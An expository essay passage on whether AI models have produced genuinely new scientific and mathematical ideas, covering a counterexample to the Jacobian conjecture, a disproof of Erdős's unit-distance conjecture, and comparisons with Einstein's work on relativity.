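Current models have also produced results that nobody had before. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, such as predicting the shape of a protein; new laws, such as Kepler's; and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. They list AI discoveries in the first two groups and put a question mark in the third.

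One of the laws is a formula for scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. In February, Anthropic (2026) discussed such a result from its competitor OpenAI. People had identified the problem, and OpenAI's model found a simple formula hidden in complicated expressions. Anthropic considered the main result to be that a certain amplitude is not zero, which would have been interesting even without the formula. The formula was still useful, since the physicists reported that the same approach had already worked for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

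Two results in mathematics come closer to a new idea. The first concerns a question of Paul Erdős about $n$ points on a flat surface: how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? A ten-by-ten grid of points has 180 such pairs, and cleverer arrangements do better. Erdős conjectured that the number never grows much faster than $n$, so that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ it stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. To disprove this, someone has to find a fixed $\delta > 0$ and arrangements of as many points as you like with at least

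$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs. An internal OpenAI model did so, and Shalyt and colleagues describe its proof as a combination of techniques from two fields of mathematics.

In Boden's terms, this is combining existing techniques. It still counts against the narrowest form of the template view, in which a model can blend only neighbouring templates, because mathematicians had not treated these two as neighbours. It fits the broader form in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, in which a vast memory would take the place of new ideas in mathematics.

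The second result is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to another by means of polynomials, such as

$$F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. For example, the map $(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y)$ has determinant 1 everywhere, and $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2,\; v)$ undoes it. Anthropic's model Fable found a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere but that no polynomial map undoes, so the conjecture is false.

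Anyone with algebra software can check such a claim without trusting Fable. They can compute the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. It is harder to say what Fable understood. Shalyt and colleagues call its construction "initially opaque" and report that later work analysed and generalised it in geometric terms. The general idea may therefore have appeared only in that later work. Fable could have found the example through some such idea of its own or through a long search, and we can't tell which from the example alone.

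Both results were new to the world, unlike a rediscovery of relativity, but neither replaced the rules of its subject. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture still worked with points and distances, and Fable still worked with polynomials.

### Would human discoveries pass?

By a strict enough standard, very few human discoveries were new either. Einstein built general relativity on the mathematics of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s, which he learned with Grossmann's help. Ernst Mach had already questioned the special status of observers who move without accelerating. The formula for time in special relativity was also known, but Henri Poincaré called the quantity in it "fictitious time", and Einstein's contribution was to identify it as actual time.

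Most of general relativity also combined existing work, so the unit-distance proof should not be dismissed for joining two existing techniques. The rest of relativity consisted of a few changes to what physicists took for granted, which is what Boden meant by transforming. Hardly anyone makes such a change in a lifetime, and *The Einstein Test* (2025) accordingly treats the ability to reproduce such discoveries as a strong sign of superintelligence. Nearly every physicist would also fail that test, so failing it would not show that an AI system only fills in templates. Misra could be right about relativity and still be wrong that AI models cannot form new mental models of ordinary problems.

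A more modest standard would be how much a new concept shortens the writing that uses it. Suppose a 50-word passage recurs in a set of proofs, and a 200-word definition lets the writer replace it with a five-word phrase. Each use saves 45 words, so by the fifth use the savings exceed the length of the definition. Astra's shorthand for the mechanisms in s5i5 would do well by this measure, although it is far less significant than the concept of space-time. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that compression might help people recognise a discovery that an AI system could not explain to them. Compression is less useful as a guide during the search. Zahavy points out that Einstein worked through equations he later abandoned and a great deal of extra mathematics before his theory became simple.

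### Showing that an idea was absent

How confidently we can say that something was missing from the training data depends on what it is. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was almost certainly missing, because publishing one would have settled a famous problem. Someone may have published one in an obscure place without seeing its importance, but mathematicians can search for it and know exactly what to look for.

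A general concept has no such definite form. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, published in 1895, the hero tells his guests that time is a fourth dimension. If a model trained only on text from before 1900 proposed space-time, a sceptic could say it had found the idea in the novel. Wells had none of the physics, so this would be a poor explanation of a working theory. But searching the training data could not rule it out, because someone would still have to decide how close a match must be to count.
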